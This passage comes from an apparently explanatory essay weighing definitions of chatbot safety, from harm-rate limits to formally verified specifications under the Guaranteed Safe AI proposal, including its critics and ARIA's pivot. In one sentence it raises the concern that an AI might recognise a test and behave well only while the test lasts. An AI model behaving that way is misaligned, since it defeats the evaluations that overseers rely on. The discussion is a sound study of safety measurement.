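Then they consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, so the world model would have to be very detailed. Designers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm, and a simpler proxy may stop tracking harm once an AI optimises against that proxy. Writing the specification in ordinary English doesn't avoid the problem.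 Wachi, Shen and Sui find natural-language constraints promising because the public can understand them, but Dalrymple and colleagues put a natural-language specification interpreted by a black-box AI at level 2 on their scale of 0 to 7.

Critics mostly object to the world model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the proposal only moves the problem, since someone must now show that the model matches reality. Andrew Dickson makes a longer case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Engineers used formal tools to check the software of the Perseverance Mars lander, but software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of a Mars mission, according to an analysis Dickson cites. Chatbots look even harder, because a developer who wants to prove that an answer won't spread misinformation can't know whether the user will post it online, put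 it in a speech or email it to a stranger, and so doesn't know whose mind to model. Even a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, answers these objections. It argues that a model doesn't have to be exact, as long as the range of outcomes it predicts includes what really happens. For example, showing that a virus can't infect people doesn't require simulating a human body. It would be enough to show that none of the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell, though this test would also rule out some useful gene therapies. The reply adds that a system can monitor its surroundings and switch to a backup when the model's predictions fail. It also argues that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least written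 down.

This is a good answer for viruses, although the test would miss another route to harm that Dickson mentions, inserting a sequence directly into a cell's DNA. It is hard to think of a similar test for a paragraph of advice that wouldn't ban nearly all advice. Errors in the model also accumulate over a long run, as small risks at each step do. By Dalrymple and colleagues' reckoning, if a model of the user may be wrong about 1% of replies, a proof that covers a 20-turn conversation guarantees safety with only 82% probability.

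The reply concedes that the approach is not promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal specification of safety. It recommends applying the approach to power grids and supply chains instead.

The largest effort to put the proposal into practice has also narrowed its aims. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme that Dalrymple launched. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, one part was meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service, by using it to control physical systems with quantitative guarantees. ARIA has cancelled the second phase of that work and turned to cybersecurity, because AI advanced faster than ARIA had projected and companies released powerful models openly anyway. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple's leading idea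 for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Such a firewall would be useful, and AI agents may well write it, but the proof would not cover what a chatbot tells people.

### Which definition loses least?

| Definition | What it needs | What goes wrong in open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on an average harm score | A numerical score and a sample of answers | Harmless answers offset harmful ones, and the score has no clear unit. |
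| Limit on the probability of harm | A yes-or-no judgement of each conversation, and a sample of conversations | People dispute the judgements, and the limit applies only to users like those in the sample. |
| Invariant safe set | A failure set, and a model of how people respond | The AI avoids only the failures it recognises, and the safe set may be empty. |
| Proof of a specification | A formal specification and a world model | Nobody has a formal definition of harmful advice. |

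For ordinary conversation, the probability of harm has the fewest problems as a definition of risk, provided that people judge whole conversations and, where possible, what happened afterwards. Estimating it requires no model of the user's beliefs, because real users supply the responses. Nobody has to decide how many insults equal one injury, though developers should set separate and much lower limits for the gravest harms. Developers can also use this definition when their harm score is poor, by training with the score and testing against people's judgements, as Dai and colleagues did.

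A limit on the rate of harm still loses much of its value when applied to language models. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful and reviewers wrongly flag 1% of the harmless ones. Among 100,000 conversations, they will report about 1,000 false alarms and at most 100 real cases, so the measured rate will mostly reflect reviewers' mistakes. Careful second reviews would help, but only where reviewers can eventually agree. The limit also gives little protection against attackers, who choose the prompts most likely to work instead of drawing them at random.

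The stricter definitions apply much better when a language model spends money, writes code or controls a machine than when it only talks. A shopping agent can have a hard limit on its budget, and a proof can cover a program whether a person or a model wrote it. An assistant that both talks and acts could reasonably have separate definitions of safety for its speech and its actions.

Researchers disagree about whether these definitions work for language models partly because they worry about different systems. Dalrymple and colleagues worry about AI that might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. A failure rate from a sample means little for such a system, so they prefer a guarantee that depends on explicit assumptions. Dickson replies, in effect, that nobody can model the threats that make testing inadequate.

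They also disagree about what better AI will fix. Dickson accepts that it will help with finding proofs, but considers modelling and specification the harder part. Bajcsy and Fisac expect more capable models to recognise more kinds of harm, so that safety improves with capability. That seems likely for mistakes that come from not knowing something, as with the metal bowl, but less likely for disputes about values. Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed about safety only 67% of the time, and some of their disagreements were probably about what ought to count as harm.
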